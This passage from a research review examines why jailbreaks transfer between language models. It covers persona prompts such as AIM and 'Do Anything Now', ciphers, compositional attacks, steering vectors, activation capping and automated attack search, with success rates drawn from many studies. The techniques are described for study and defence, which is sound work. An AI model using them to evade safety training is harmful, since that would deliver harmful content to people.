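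Angell and colleagues tested the role of representations on 20 open-weight chat models from Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 ready-made attacks to the 313 StrongREJECT requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They ran every prompt ten times on every model and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT judge. Because all the models received the same text, the experiment concerns prompt transfer rather than method transfer.

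They summarised the ten scores for a prompt in two ways. Strength is the average score and success is the highest:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, s₂, …, s₁₀)

A prompt that produced nine refusals and one answer rated 0.8 would have a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. Such differences were common, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from 0 to 1. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called ten responses "nowhere near enough", because some harmful answers appear only once in thousands of attempts.

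To measure similarity, the researchers gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others with the closest representations. These are its nearest neighbours. The similarity of models A and B is the number of neighbour pairs that appear in both models' lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

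similarity = |G_A ∩ G_B| / |G_A ∪ G_B|

Here G_A is the set of all neighbour pairs for model A. If two models shared 50 of every 100 neighbours, their similarity would be 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. The measure works for models of different sizes because it compares lists of neighbours rather than the numbers themselves.

Finally, the researchers measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would reach a success score of at least 0.5 on another (the target). They used a standard measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that reached that score on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that didn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

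Strength was never a poor predictor between highly similar models, but between less similar models it was sometimes poor and sometimes just as good. Angell described the correlation across all 20 models as loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six are that large, giving 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The AUROC measures how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts whether it works on the target, not how often prompts transfer. It would be perfect even if only 1% of the prompts worked on the target, as long as those were the strongest 1% on the source. Some of the agreement may also reflect the prompts more than the models, because a mild request that every model answers, or a code that none of them can read, makes any two models look more alike in this test.

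Similar models also usually come from the same family, and models in a family often share training data, so similar gaps in safety training would produce much the same correlation. A listener at Angell's talk gave the example of a Llama model before and after its refusal training. The two versions would have almost the same representations of harmless prompts but refuse very different things. Angell replied that harmless prompts are a weaker test of similarity, so a correlation found with them is more impressive. That is fair, but the example still suggests that similar representations are not enough for transfer. All 20 models had gone through safety training, so the data contain no pair like the listener's.

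None of the tests included external safeguards, and closed commercial models may be much larger than any of the 20.

### Which kinds of prompt transferred

In the later, published version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that persona-style jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. They see this as support for their explanation, since persona-style jailbreaks are written in natural language and would draw on representations that models share, while ciphers would depend on the quirks of each model.

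Their "persona-style" category is broad, however. In the talk, Angell included requests that another language model had rewritten as hypothetical or educational, or with an appeal to authority. Most of these don't ask the model to take on a persona. The AIM prompt does, by having the model play an amoral chatbot, but it worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models and was weak on the rest. The models it worked well on included Qwen2.5-7B, where its average strength was almost 0.9, and apparently the Gemma 2 models. Angell mentioned that AIM had the largest gap between models of any attack in the set. The category's high transfer may therefore be due more to politely reworded requests than to personas.

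The poor transfer of ciphers may also have a simpler explanation. Thirteen of the 20 models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and many of them may be unable to decode the request. In one example from the talk, the attack removed all the vowels from a request for software to take over someone's computer. The model inferred that the user wanted to control another machine and explained an ordinary remote-login tool. The StrongREJECT judge would give such an answer a low score. Mismatched generalization predicts that ciphers will fail in this way on models that can't decode them. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger Claude models could read ciphers that a weaker one could not, so ciphers might transfer better between more capable models. The 20-model study can't settle this, since its largest models are still modest.

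At least two of the 33 attacks are compositional prompts taken from Wei and colleagues, who called them combinations. Both combine an encoding with rules about the form of the answer. Because they depend on the encoding, I expect them to transfer more like ciphers than like plain-language prompts. AIM is also compositional, but it combines a character with a fictional frame and rules about wording, so the compositional prompts in the set differ greatly. The set contains no many-shot attack, and the closest is a prompt with a few planted examples in a data format.

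### Making two models more alike

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change the similarity. They trained a "student" model on answers that a "teacher" model from a different family gave to harmless questions only. The training data also included some of the student's own refusals, to preserve its ability to refuse.

They did this with three pairs of models, and similarity increased in all three. For the largest pair (a 27-billion-parameter Gemma as teacher and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen as student), it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. After the training, prompts that were strong on the student had higher average success on the teacher, though the improvement was slight for the smaller models and greater for the largest pair. The researchers also used an automated search to make new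 attacks on each student, and these too transferred better after the training.

This is better evidence than the correlation, but the 10,329 fixed prompts did not become more effective on the teacher, which stayed the same throughout the experiment. Instead, a different set of prompts came to count as strong on the student, and a prompt's success on the student became a better predictor of its success on the teacher. Only the newly made attacks could have become more effective.

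For example, Llama 3.1 8B, the teacher in one pair, mostly resisted the AIM prompt, while the student, Qwen2.5-7B, did not. After training on Llama's harmless answers, the student began to refuse AIM too, although nothing in the training targeted that prompt. AIM then dropped out of the student's list of strong prompts, which raised the list's average success on the teacher. Angell cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from this one attack.

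So training on harmless answers can carry over something that affects jailbreaks. It is less clear whether that something is the representations, because the training also changed how the student tends to answer, and transfer did not grow closely in step with similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that this mismatch arose because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. They conclude that jailbreaks result from a deeper flaw than incomplete safety training, and therefore recommend external safeguards. But the experiment used only three pairs and one training procedure, and it does not rule out shared gaps in safety training as another cause. Angell describes persona prompts as setting helpfulness against harmlessness and pushing the model towards helpfulness, which is close to Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. In the talk,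 Angell also suggested that researchers have failed to find the mechanism behind jailbreaks because there are several.

### Whether different attacks share a mechanism

Two studies compared how attacks work inside individual models to look for a common mechanism, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Neither measured transfer between models, but if attacks work in different ways, evidence that persona prompts transfer is little help in predicting whether many-shot attacks do.

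Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests. (35 × 300 is 10,500, so the other 300 may be the plain requests.) One of the attacks was a "multi-shot" attack based on the work of Anil and colleagues. They ran the prompts on five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

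The probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models, and at least 70% on the other two, when tested on kinds of attack included in their training data. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. The probes' average accuracy on the omitted attack was usually under 70%, and many did worse than random guessing. The probes did consistently better on the Mistral model, which had no explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, although they accept that there might be a common feature their probes could not detect.

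The probes may also have failed because some attacks succeed far more often than others, so a probe could do well by recognising the attack and learning its usual success rate. This shortcut would be useless for an unfamiliar attack, even if all the attacks had the same mechanism. A further experiment makes it less likely that the probes had learned only the shortcut. The researchers nearly doubled the rate at which models complied with plain harmful requests by changing the models' activations in the direction that the probes associated with success. Changes in the opposite direction reduced compliance. The probes had evidently found something that affects behaviour, though not necessarily something common to all attacks.

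Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had more success in finding common ground. They started with 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each kind that worked well, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations with the jailbreak and without it. They then took prompts that had already succeeded and subtracted a vector from the activations as the model processed them, a technique called steering. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still succeeded, averaged over all the kinds of jailbreak tested on that model:

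| Source of the vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM (persona) | 4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4 |
| "Evil confidant" (persona) | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 11 |
| A few planted examples | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated tasks around the request | 2 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Random vector | 66 | 57 | 61 | 71 |

Ball and colleagues found that a vector from a persona prompt could prevent jailbreaks that used no persona, including those that used a meaningless string of characters. Adding a vector to a plain harmful request often produced a jailbreak, and did so far more often than adding a random vector. Most of the vectors also pointed in roughly similar directions. They infer that the attacks share a component.

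The researchers considered whether this component could be a reduction in how harmful the request appears to the model. They compared the activations with a direction that separates harmful from harmless questions. Most effective jailbreaks did reduce the apparent harmfulness, but the size of the reduction did not match the success rate. Poems and unrelated tasks reduced it most but were not the most successful attacks. The "evil confidant" persona reduced it relatively little on Qwen1.5 and still succeeded 97% of the time. One explanation the researchers offer is that instruction following can prevail even when the model represents the request as harmful, which is another case of competing objectives. Disguised requests may work more by concealing the harm.

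The two studies can both be right. Attacks might weaken refusal in different ways, each leaving signs that a probe trained on the others would miss, while subtracting a vector could restore refusal however the attack had weakened it. The vectors also capture whether a jailbreak is present, whereas the probes capture whether it succeeds.

The choice of models and attacks may have contributed to the disagreement. Some attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on the models in the steering study, while the median attack in the probe study succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model. The probes did better on Mistral, which suggests that attacks may look more alike in models that are easy to jailbreak. Ball and colleagues also left out the main encodings, such as Base64, and attacks that need several turns, and they expected that many-shot attacks might work quite differently.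 The common component they found could therefore apply to most short persona and plain-language compositional prompts but not to ciphers or many-shot attacks.

### Why text can transfer when internal changes do not

Some of the same researchers later studied transfer directly, though for the meaningless strings that an automated search adds to a request. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examined these strings using the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that is associated with refusing. Transfer was related to how strongly the request alone activated this pattern, how far the string pushed the activations away from it, and how much the string changed them in other directions. Similarity of meaning between requests was only weakly related to transfer.

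This would help explain why a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. A prompt that barely prevents a refusal could fail on a slightly different model, while a much stronger one has some margin. This explanation also fits the idea that attacks produce the same result in different ways. But the same measurements might not predict transfer for readable prompts, such as a persona or a long series of examples.

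*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, also from October 2025, distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. It reports that attacks on representations jailbroke the language models they were made for but failed on others. Between models that handle both images and text, such attacks could transfer only when the two models' representations were closely enough aligned. The jailbreak vectors in the steering study also change internal representations, so a vector taken from one model would probably not work in another.

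Persona, compositional and many-shot jailbreaks all consist of text, which every language model can take in, so nothing about their form prevents them from transferring. That doesn't guarantee that they will, as AIM's failure on most of the 20 models shows. But it may explain why some pairs of models in Angell and colleagues' data were vulnerable to many of the same prompts despite having little similarity. A text attack may not need the close match between representations that an internal attack does.

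## Persona prompts

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text in many voices, because predicting the next line of a novel, a court transcript or a forum argument requires keeping track of who is speaking. Some of those voices belong to people who would willingly help with a burglary. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training preserves this ability and refines one character, the Assistant, which the model plays by default. On this view, the model refuses a request when the Assistant would refuse it, and a persona prompt makes a different speaker more probable, one who would be unlikely to refuse.

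As evidence, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic cite research in which training GPT-4o on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in general. One of the internal features that became more active also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the model seems to have moved towards a kind of character it had learned in pretraining. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account explains, and it doesn't fit every jailbreak. For example, the meaningless strings that automated searches produce don't suggest any particular speaker. Marks and colleagues suspect that these strings make the model play the Assistant badly rather than play a different character.

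The account gives a reason to expect transfer, since models trained on similar text should know many of the same characters. If one model can play a persona, others should be able to play it too. But post-training may tie some models to the Assistant more firmly than others, which could be why the AIM prompt worked well on only three to six of the 20 models that Angell and colleagues tested.

### Characters, scenes and professions

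A role-play prompt may assign the model a character, set a fictional scene, claim a professional purpose, or do all three. Giarrusso and colleagues cite a subdivision of assigned characters into defined personas and imaginary AIs, with "superior", "opposite" and "alternate" modes for the imaginary AIs.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured some of these elements separately. They wrote four prompts to place around a harmful request, set in academic research, military intelligence, security testing and historical analysis. They divided each into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Then they tried every combination with 457 requests on three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied harmfully, averaged over models, prompts and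 two sets of requests:

| Rest of the prompt | Without the persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| Request and scenario | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| Request and closing instructions | 26.4 | 50.9 |
| Request, scenario and closing instructions | 65.8 | 80.2 |

The persona added less than 4 percentage points on its own but 31 when the prompt already had a scenario. Its average contribution over the four rows is about 18 points, compared with about 27 for the scenario and 30 for the closing instructions. Testing the persona alone would therefore miss most of its effect, and testing only the whole prompt could lead researchers to attribute the full 66-point increase to the persona, though most of it depends on the other parts.

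These personas were all professionals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a criminal or a rule-breaking AI would have had a much larger effect on its own. The scenarios were also mostly professional, so they are weak evidence about fictional ones.

*DeflectBench* (2026) also found that framing can matter more than content. It tested whether four models would write arguments containing deliberate fallacies, such as personal attacks on an opponent. Some models refused nearly all the personal attacks when asked directly, but a framing that involved a coach brought refusals close to zero on all four. The framings also differed in output format and stated purpose, so the role may not have caused the change. The coach framing changed the answers too. At least 89% of those that complied labelled the fallacy, so a reader might reasonably consider them lessons in rhetoric rather than jailbreaks.

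### Persona prompts written by GPT-4

Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on whether persona prompts transfer between models, in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They listed 43 kinds of content that companies prohibited. For each, GPT-4 wrote one question, invented five characters who would answer it harmfully, and wrote three prompts for each character. The researchers collected three answers per prompt from each of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna-33B, or 1,935 answers per model. For comparison, they asked each model every question 20 times without a persona.

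| Model | Harmful without persona | Harmful with persona | Transfer ratio γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% | – |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% | 1.44 |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% | 0.85 |

(One sentence in the paper swaps the results for Claude 2 and Vicuna, but its abstract and tables agree with the figures given here.) Shah and colleagues emphasise that harmful answers from GPT-4 became 185 times more common. That multiple is unreliable because the baseline of 0.23% is only two of 860 answers. If the baseline had been four harmful answers, the multiple would have been about 92. The increase of 42 percentage points describes the effect more reliably.

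The ratios divide each model's rate by GPT-4's, so Claude 2's is 61.03 / 42.48, or 1.44. Subtracting each model's rate without a persona before dividing changes the ratios only slightly, to 1.41 and 0.84. The prompt text was the same for both models, so the 1.44 means that Claude 2 was easier to jailbreak with it than GPT-4 was.

GPT-4 was also the "source" in a rather weak sense. The researchers developed their method while experimenting on it and used it to write the prompts, but they didn't adjust the prompts according to its answers. If we called Vicuna the source instead, the same data would give ratios of 1.70 for Claude 2 and 1.18 for GPT-4. Prompts optimised against one model should lose some effectiveness on others, and γ can measure that loss. These prompts were hardly optimised against GPT-4, so the ratios mostly compare how vulnerable the three models were.

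Another difference is that Claude 2 received the persona in the user's message, because it had no system prompt at the time, while GPT-4 and Vicuna received it as a system prompt. The rates also varied considerably by category. Vicuna's overall rate was lower than GPT-4's, but it gave more harmful answers in about a third of the categories. Its rate was 84% against GPT-4's 58% on insider trading, and 2% against 27% on body shaming.

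### What the judge counted

GPT-4 also judged whether each answer contained harmful content related to the category. On 300 answers that the researchers labelled themselves, its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.66, so it missed about a third of the harmful answers. Shah and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower bounds. If GPT-4's precision and recall were the same for every model, we could estimate the true rates by multiplying the reported ones by 0.91 / 0.66, which gives about 59% for GPT-4, 84% for Claude 2 and 50% for Vicuna. The ratios between models would stay the same unless GPT-4 judged its own style of answer more or less strictly than the others', which we can't rule out from a single pooled sample of 300.

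A larger problem is that many of the questions were harmless. GPT-4's safety training kept it from writing explicitly harmful ones, so for disinformation it wrote a question about how someone might spread their perspective widely. An ordinary assistant would answer that with advice about blogging. The low rates of harmful answers without a persona therefore don't show that the models were refusing, and the persona often supplied the harmful intent instead of overcoming a refusal. Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as starting from a request for restricted behaviour, so some of these successes would not count as jailbreaks.

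The judge also didn't check whether an answer was useful, whereas a judge like StrongREJECT would also check whether instructions were specific and convincing. The three models together produced harmful answers 96% of the time on xenophobia and 81% on sexism, but only 10% on malware and 3% on theft. It seems easier to get a bigoted opinion from a character than technical help, though there were exceptions, such as insider trading at 71%. An opinion can be harmful without any special knowledge.

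The study shows that persona prompts can be cheap and quick to produce. Forty-five answers for a category cost under $3 and took less than ten minutes. A person who corrected the generated prompts and continued the conversation could get harmful answers to almost every question. This usually took 10 to 30 minutes, compared with one to four hours to write a prompt by hand. GPT-3.5 generally failed to write prompts that worked, so the method depended on a more capable model to write them.

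### Finding the Assistant inside the model

If persona prompts replace the Assistant with another character, the change should be visible in the model's activations. Researchers look for it with persona vectors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they start from a written description of a trait, such as "evil", and collect activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The difference between the two averages is the vector, calculated in the same way as a jailbreak vector. Researchers can add it to strengthen the trait or subtract it to weaken the trait. According to Marks and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that system prompts, examples in a prompt and further training can all shift a model along the same vectors. Persona prompts and many-shot attacks might therefore share part of a mechanism, although that work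 is not a direct test of either attack.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the idea to jailbreaks. Persona prompts strongly activated the "evil" vector, while direct malicious requests, which failed, left it near its normal level. But the experiment used models already fine-tuned to have an evil character, so it may be weak evidence about ordinary models.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied three ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles and answer 240 questions under five descriptions of every role. They averaged the activations for each role and used a standard statistical method to find the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals,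 such as consultants and reviewers. The default Assistant was very near the professional end. They defined the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the other characters.

The roles' positions along the main direction correlated above 0.92 between any two of the models. So models from three companies represent largely the same characters as unlike the Assistant, which is roughly what a persona prompt would need in order to transfer. The finer distinctions were much less similar across models, and the third direction in Gemma was nearly unrelated to the third in the other two. In Gemma, the only one of the three whose base model was available to compare, the directions were nearly the same before post-training. This supports the claim that post-training selects from characters the model already has.

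### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether moving away from the Assistant makes harmful answers more likely. In the first turn of a conversation, the model took on one of the 275 roles and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation between conversations (the squared correlations). The kind of character also matters, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

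This may be the best available test of character by itself, because it used ordinary role descriptions rather than finished jailbreaks. It also helps explain why Chowdhury and colleagues' professional personas had so little effect alone, since professionals are close to the Assistant. It does less to explain why the same personas became much more effective when combined with a scenario.

Lu and colleagues also reused the persona prompts of Shah and colleagues. On 1,100 combinations of prompt and question, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The prompts date from 2023 and worked on models released later, which is good evidence that prompts transfer among open-weight models. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones because DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. Its judgments matched a human's on 91.6%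 of a sample of 200.

When the researchers pushed the activations towards the Assistant, harmful answers became much less common. Refusals rose only slightly in some models. More often the model stayed on topic but gave harmless advice, so a person posing as an extremist might get suggestions for a boycott rather than for sabotage. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

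A persona may also wear off. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Questions about the character's background moved the activations further from the Assistant, while requests for explanations moved them back. After several explanations, the model refused to answer a question about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions. Elsewhere in the study, the latest user message predicted the model's position far better than it predicted the change in position since the previous turn. One conversation is weak evidence, but if the pattern is general, attackers who want practical instructions have a difficulty, because asking for instructions also makes the model behave like the Assistant.

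The character account also predicts that a model playing a villain can still represent a request as harmful while answering it. Chowdhury and colleagues compared each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured how differently the model represented the two. When role play had overcome a refusal, this difference kept about 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the words of the request. At the point where the answer begins, it kept only 9% to 14%, compared with 26% to 30% when the model still refused. This fits Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's earlier finding that the "evil confidant" persona succeeded on Qwen1.5 without greatly reducing the apparent harmfulness of the request.

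Part of the contrast arises because these models process text from left to right. Closing instructions can't affect how the model processes the words before them, but they can affect the start of the answer. The pattern is also compatible with Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives, in which instructions override safety training without any change of character.

### Holding a model to its default character

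A developer with access to a model's activations could try to keep it near the Assistant. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 10. An activation at position 7 gives min(−3, 0), or −3, so the rule adds 3v and moves the activation to 10. An activation at 12 gives min(2, 0), or 0, so the rule leaves it unchanged.

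They tried this on Qwen and Llama, at different layers and with different minimums. The best settings applied the minimum to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set it at about the Assistant's normal position. Harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

That is a large reduction, but far from a complete defence. Starting from a rate between 65% and 89%, it would leave between 26% and 35% of answers harmful. The researchers also chose the settings by their results on these same kinds of test, so the effect might be smaller on new prompts. None of the four ability tests measured acting or fiction, the uses that a restriction on character would be most likely to damage. In the information broker conversation, however, the capped model still accepted the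 role, then refused or suggested ethical alternatives.

Cruder changes to the activations can make models refuse too much. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted activations to undo the effect of a role-play scenario, compliance with harmful requests fell, but refusals of harmless ones rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 87.4 in Gemma 2 9B. Capping may cause fewer of these refusals because it doesn't change activations that are already near the Assistant, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same models and requests.

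Reminding the model who it is supposed to be may also help. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions, where models can drift from the Assistant's manner without any attack. A single reminder largely restored that manner. Lu and colleagues had found little drift in coding conversations of up to 15 turns, so drift may depend on the length of the conversation. A reminder needs no access to activations, but recovering from accidental drift is probably easier than resisting a prompt designed to keep the model in another character.

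Marks and colleagues suggest changing the training data instead, by adding stories in which AIs behave admirably, so that the model has better characters to draw on. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that more descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour in pretraining led to correspondingly better or worse behaviour after post-training. Adding such stories could plausibly also make the Assistant harder to displace, but that is a separate question from whether its default behaviour improves.

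### Recent models and ordinary role play

Developers also train models against particular characters once these become well known. Shah and colleagues noted that "Do Anything Now" had already reached its eleventh version in 2023, as users rewrote it after each fix. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, collected 78 handwritten jailbreaks from a public website and observed that such prompts often stop working quickly because developers patch them. They split the prompts into phrases, sorted these by type, and had language models turn them into new scenarios and refine the results. They report an average success rate of 82%, but they identified violations by searching answers for refusal phrases, which can greatly overstate success.

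*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with six fixed disguises for harmful requests, one of them role play in the style of "Do Anything Now". Franco tried each disguise on 7,826 requests, for a total of 46,956 attempts per model. Only 80 succeeded on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Franco doesn't report role play separately from the other disguises, which include ciphers, but even if it accounted for every success, its success rate would have been 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5.

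Another attack, which used new wording, did better. A language model rewrote each request once, using persuasive strategies such as appeals to authority, hypothetical questions and role play. The standard for success was strict, since at least four of five judge models had to classify an answer as harmful. The attack succeeded 3.00% of the time on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. A different, more recent model rewrote the requests for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase.

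These results suggest that famous persona prompts no longer transfer to the best-defended models, while the broader method of reframing a request sometimes does. They don't show how much of the remaining risk comes from personas, because the persuasive rewriting mixed several strategies. Other models may be much less resistant. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, refused 99.4% of one set of harmful requests when they were asked plainly, but none when they were placed inside any of the four role-play prompts. A high refusal rate on plain requests is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist a persona.

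Training models to refuse all unpleasant characters would block legitimate uses, such as writing a murderer in a novel or practising negotiation with someone dishonest. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models already portray villains less faithfully than good characters, and have particular trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training. Models that were better at general conversation were not reliably better at playing villains. A model could in principle portray a convincing poisoner without giving a usable recipe, but it would have to separate the character's manner from the harmful information the character would have.

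## Manual prompts that combine several techniques

Many persona prompts people share online are also compositional. Besides assigning a character, they may tell the model how to open its answer, which words to avoid, or why the request is legitimate. When such a prompt works on several models, the cause could be one technique that works on all of them, or the combination. The difference matters to developers because training a model against one technique may defeat a prompt that depends on it but do little against a prompt whose parts reinforce each other.

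### Why combining might help, and why it might not

The main argument for combining techniques is that a model may have seen many harmful requests in a character's voice and many in an unusual format during safety training, but few that use both. A request that combines them is then less like the training examples than a request that uses either one alone, and Giarrusso and colleagues note that models may become more vulnerable as this difference grows. The number of combinations also rises quickly with the number of techniques. Twelve techniques give 66 pairs, 220 groups of three, and 4,083 combinations of two or more, even if we ignore their order. Wei and colleagues suggest that combinations may be the hardest attacks to defend against, partly because there are so many of them.

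A combined prompt might also do better because it has several chances to succeed. If two techniques each work on 20% of requests, independently of each other, at least one works on 36% of requests (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). An attacker who tried them one after the other would do equally well. Only a success rate above 36% would suggest that the techniques reinforce each other.

But techniques can also interfere with each other. One may undo another, as when a program scrambles the letters of a request and a second program paraphrases the result in tidy English. A technique such as a cipher may leave the model unable to read the request. If developers have trained a model to recognise one of the techniques, including it may cause a refusal that the others would have avoided. When Wei and colleagues put a harmless question about a mythical creature inside some well-known role-play prompts, Claude v1.3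 refused to answer.

### Handwritten combinations in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested some 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison. They labelled the answers by hand. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because it compares combinations with their parts. The simplest combination joined an encoding with two kinds of instruction about the answer. The researchers then added rules of style, and finally a request for a particular kind of document. The table gives the percentage of the 32 main test requests that each prompt got answered:

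| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Encoding | 34 | 38 | 3 |
| Instruction about how the answer opens | 22 | 0 | 28 |
| Rules about the answer's wording | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| These three techniques combined | 56 | 66 | 0 |
| Four techniques | 69 | 84 | 3 |
| Five techniques | 94 | 81 | 3 |
| AIM (character, fictional frame and rules) | 75 | 0 | 97 |

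On GPT-4 and Claude, every one of the researchers' own combinations did better than any of its parts that they tested alone. It is less clear that the parts reinforced each other. If the three techniques had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on 61% of requests for GPT-4 and 48% for Claude. The combination succeeded on 56% and 66%, respectively. With only 32 requests, GPT-4's result is compatible with independence, while Claude's is some evidence of reinforcement. The figures that assume independence may also overstate what trying the techniques separately would achieve, because techniques often succeed on the same easy requests.

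The encoding itself is a better example of techniques reinforcing each other. It combined an encoded request with an instruction to encode the answer. On GPT-4, the encoded request alone succeeded 9% of the time and the encoded answer alone 6%, but the two together succeeded 34% of the time. On Claude, the figures were 0%, 3% and 38%. Wei and colleagues think the encoded answer helped because whether a model refuses depends partly on the text it has already written.

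Adding techniques didn't always help. The fifth raised the number of successes on GPT-4 from 22 to 30 out of 32, but on Claude successes went from 27 to 26. Results were similar when the two prompts were run on 317 other requests. The fifth technique raised GPT-4's success rate from 86% to 93%, while Claude's went from 89% to 87%, a change within the margin of error.

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how a combination can fail to transfer. It rarely refused these encoded prompts, but almost all its answers were unclear. It also failed to answer the harmless question in the same format, so it evidently couldn't read the prompts. By contrast, AIM, which uses plain language, worked on 97% of requests on the same model. Wei and colleagues concluded that some vulnerabilities appear only once a model is capable enough to follow a complicated prompt.

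AIM failed completely on Claude for a different reason. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Of the four role-play prompts that the researchers took from a popular website, three never succeeded on Claude and the fourth succeeded 9% of the time. Training against one technique apparently defeated prompts that depended on it, even when they also used other techniques. Claude was still vulnerable, since for every request at least one of the other attacks succeeded.

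*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found a similar gain on a model trained with newer methods, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which learned to reason about safety before answering. The experiment combined a comparison layout, an expert persona and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The success rate was 14.3% with the layout alone and 71.4% with all three. Shida and colleagues suggest that the extra tasks leave the model with less capacity to judge whether the request is safe.

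The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers used 70 prompts, ten for each of seven kinds of harm, but report results as the number of kinds for which an attack succeeded, so 14.3% is one out of seven and 71.4% is five. They give no result for the persona or the self-assessment alone. The three pairs of techniques succeeded for two, three and five kinds of harm, so the best pair did as well as all three techniques together. The researchers also did not try adding an equally demanding but harmless task, which would have helped separate overload from the techniques' other effects. They tested only one model, so the experiment provides no evidence about transfer.

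### Searching for combinations

People can write only a few combinations by hand, so researchers have built systems that combine human-invented techniques automatically. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language for this purpose. Each technique is a small program that turns one text into another, and an attack is a chain of these programs. In each round of an automated search, a language model was given 15 existing attacks and proposed 20 new ones. The system tried each valid proposal on five harmful requests and added the ones with above-average success to its pool of examples. The resulting attacks are made of human techniques, but they are dynamic because the search used the target model's answers. An attacker without such a system would probably find weaker ones.

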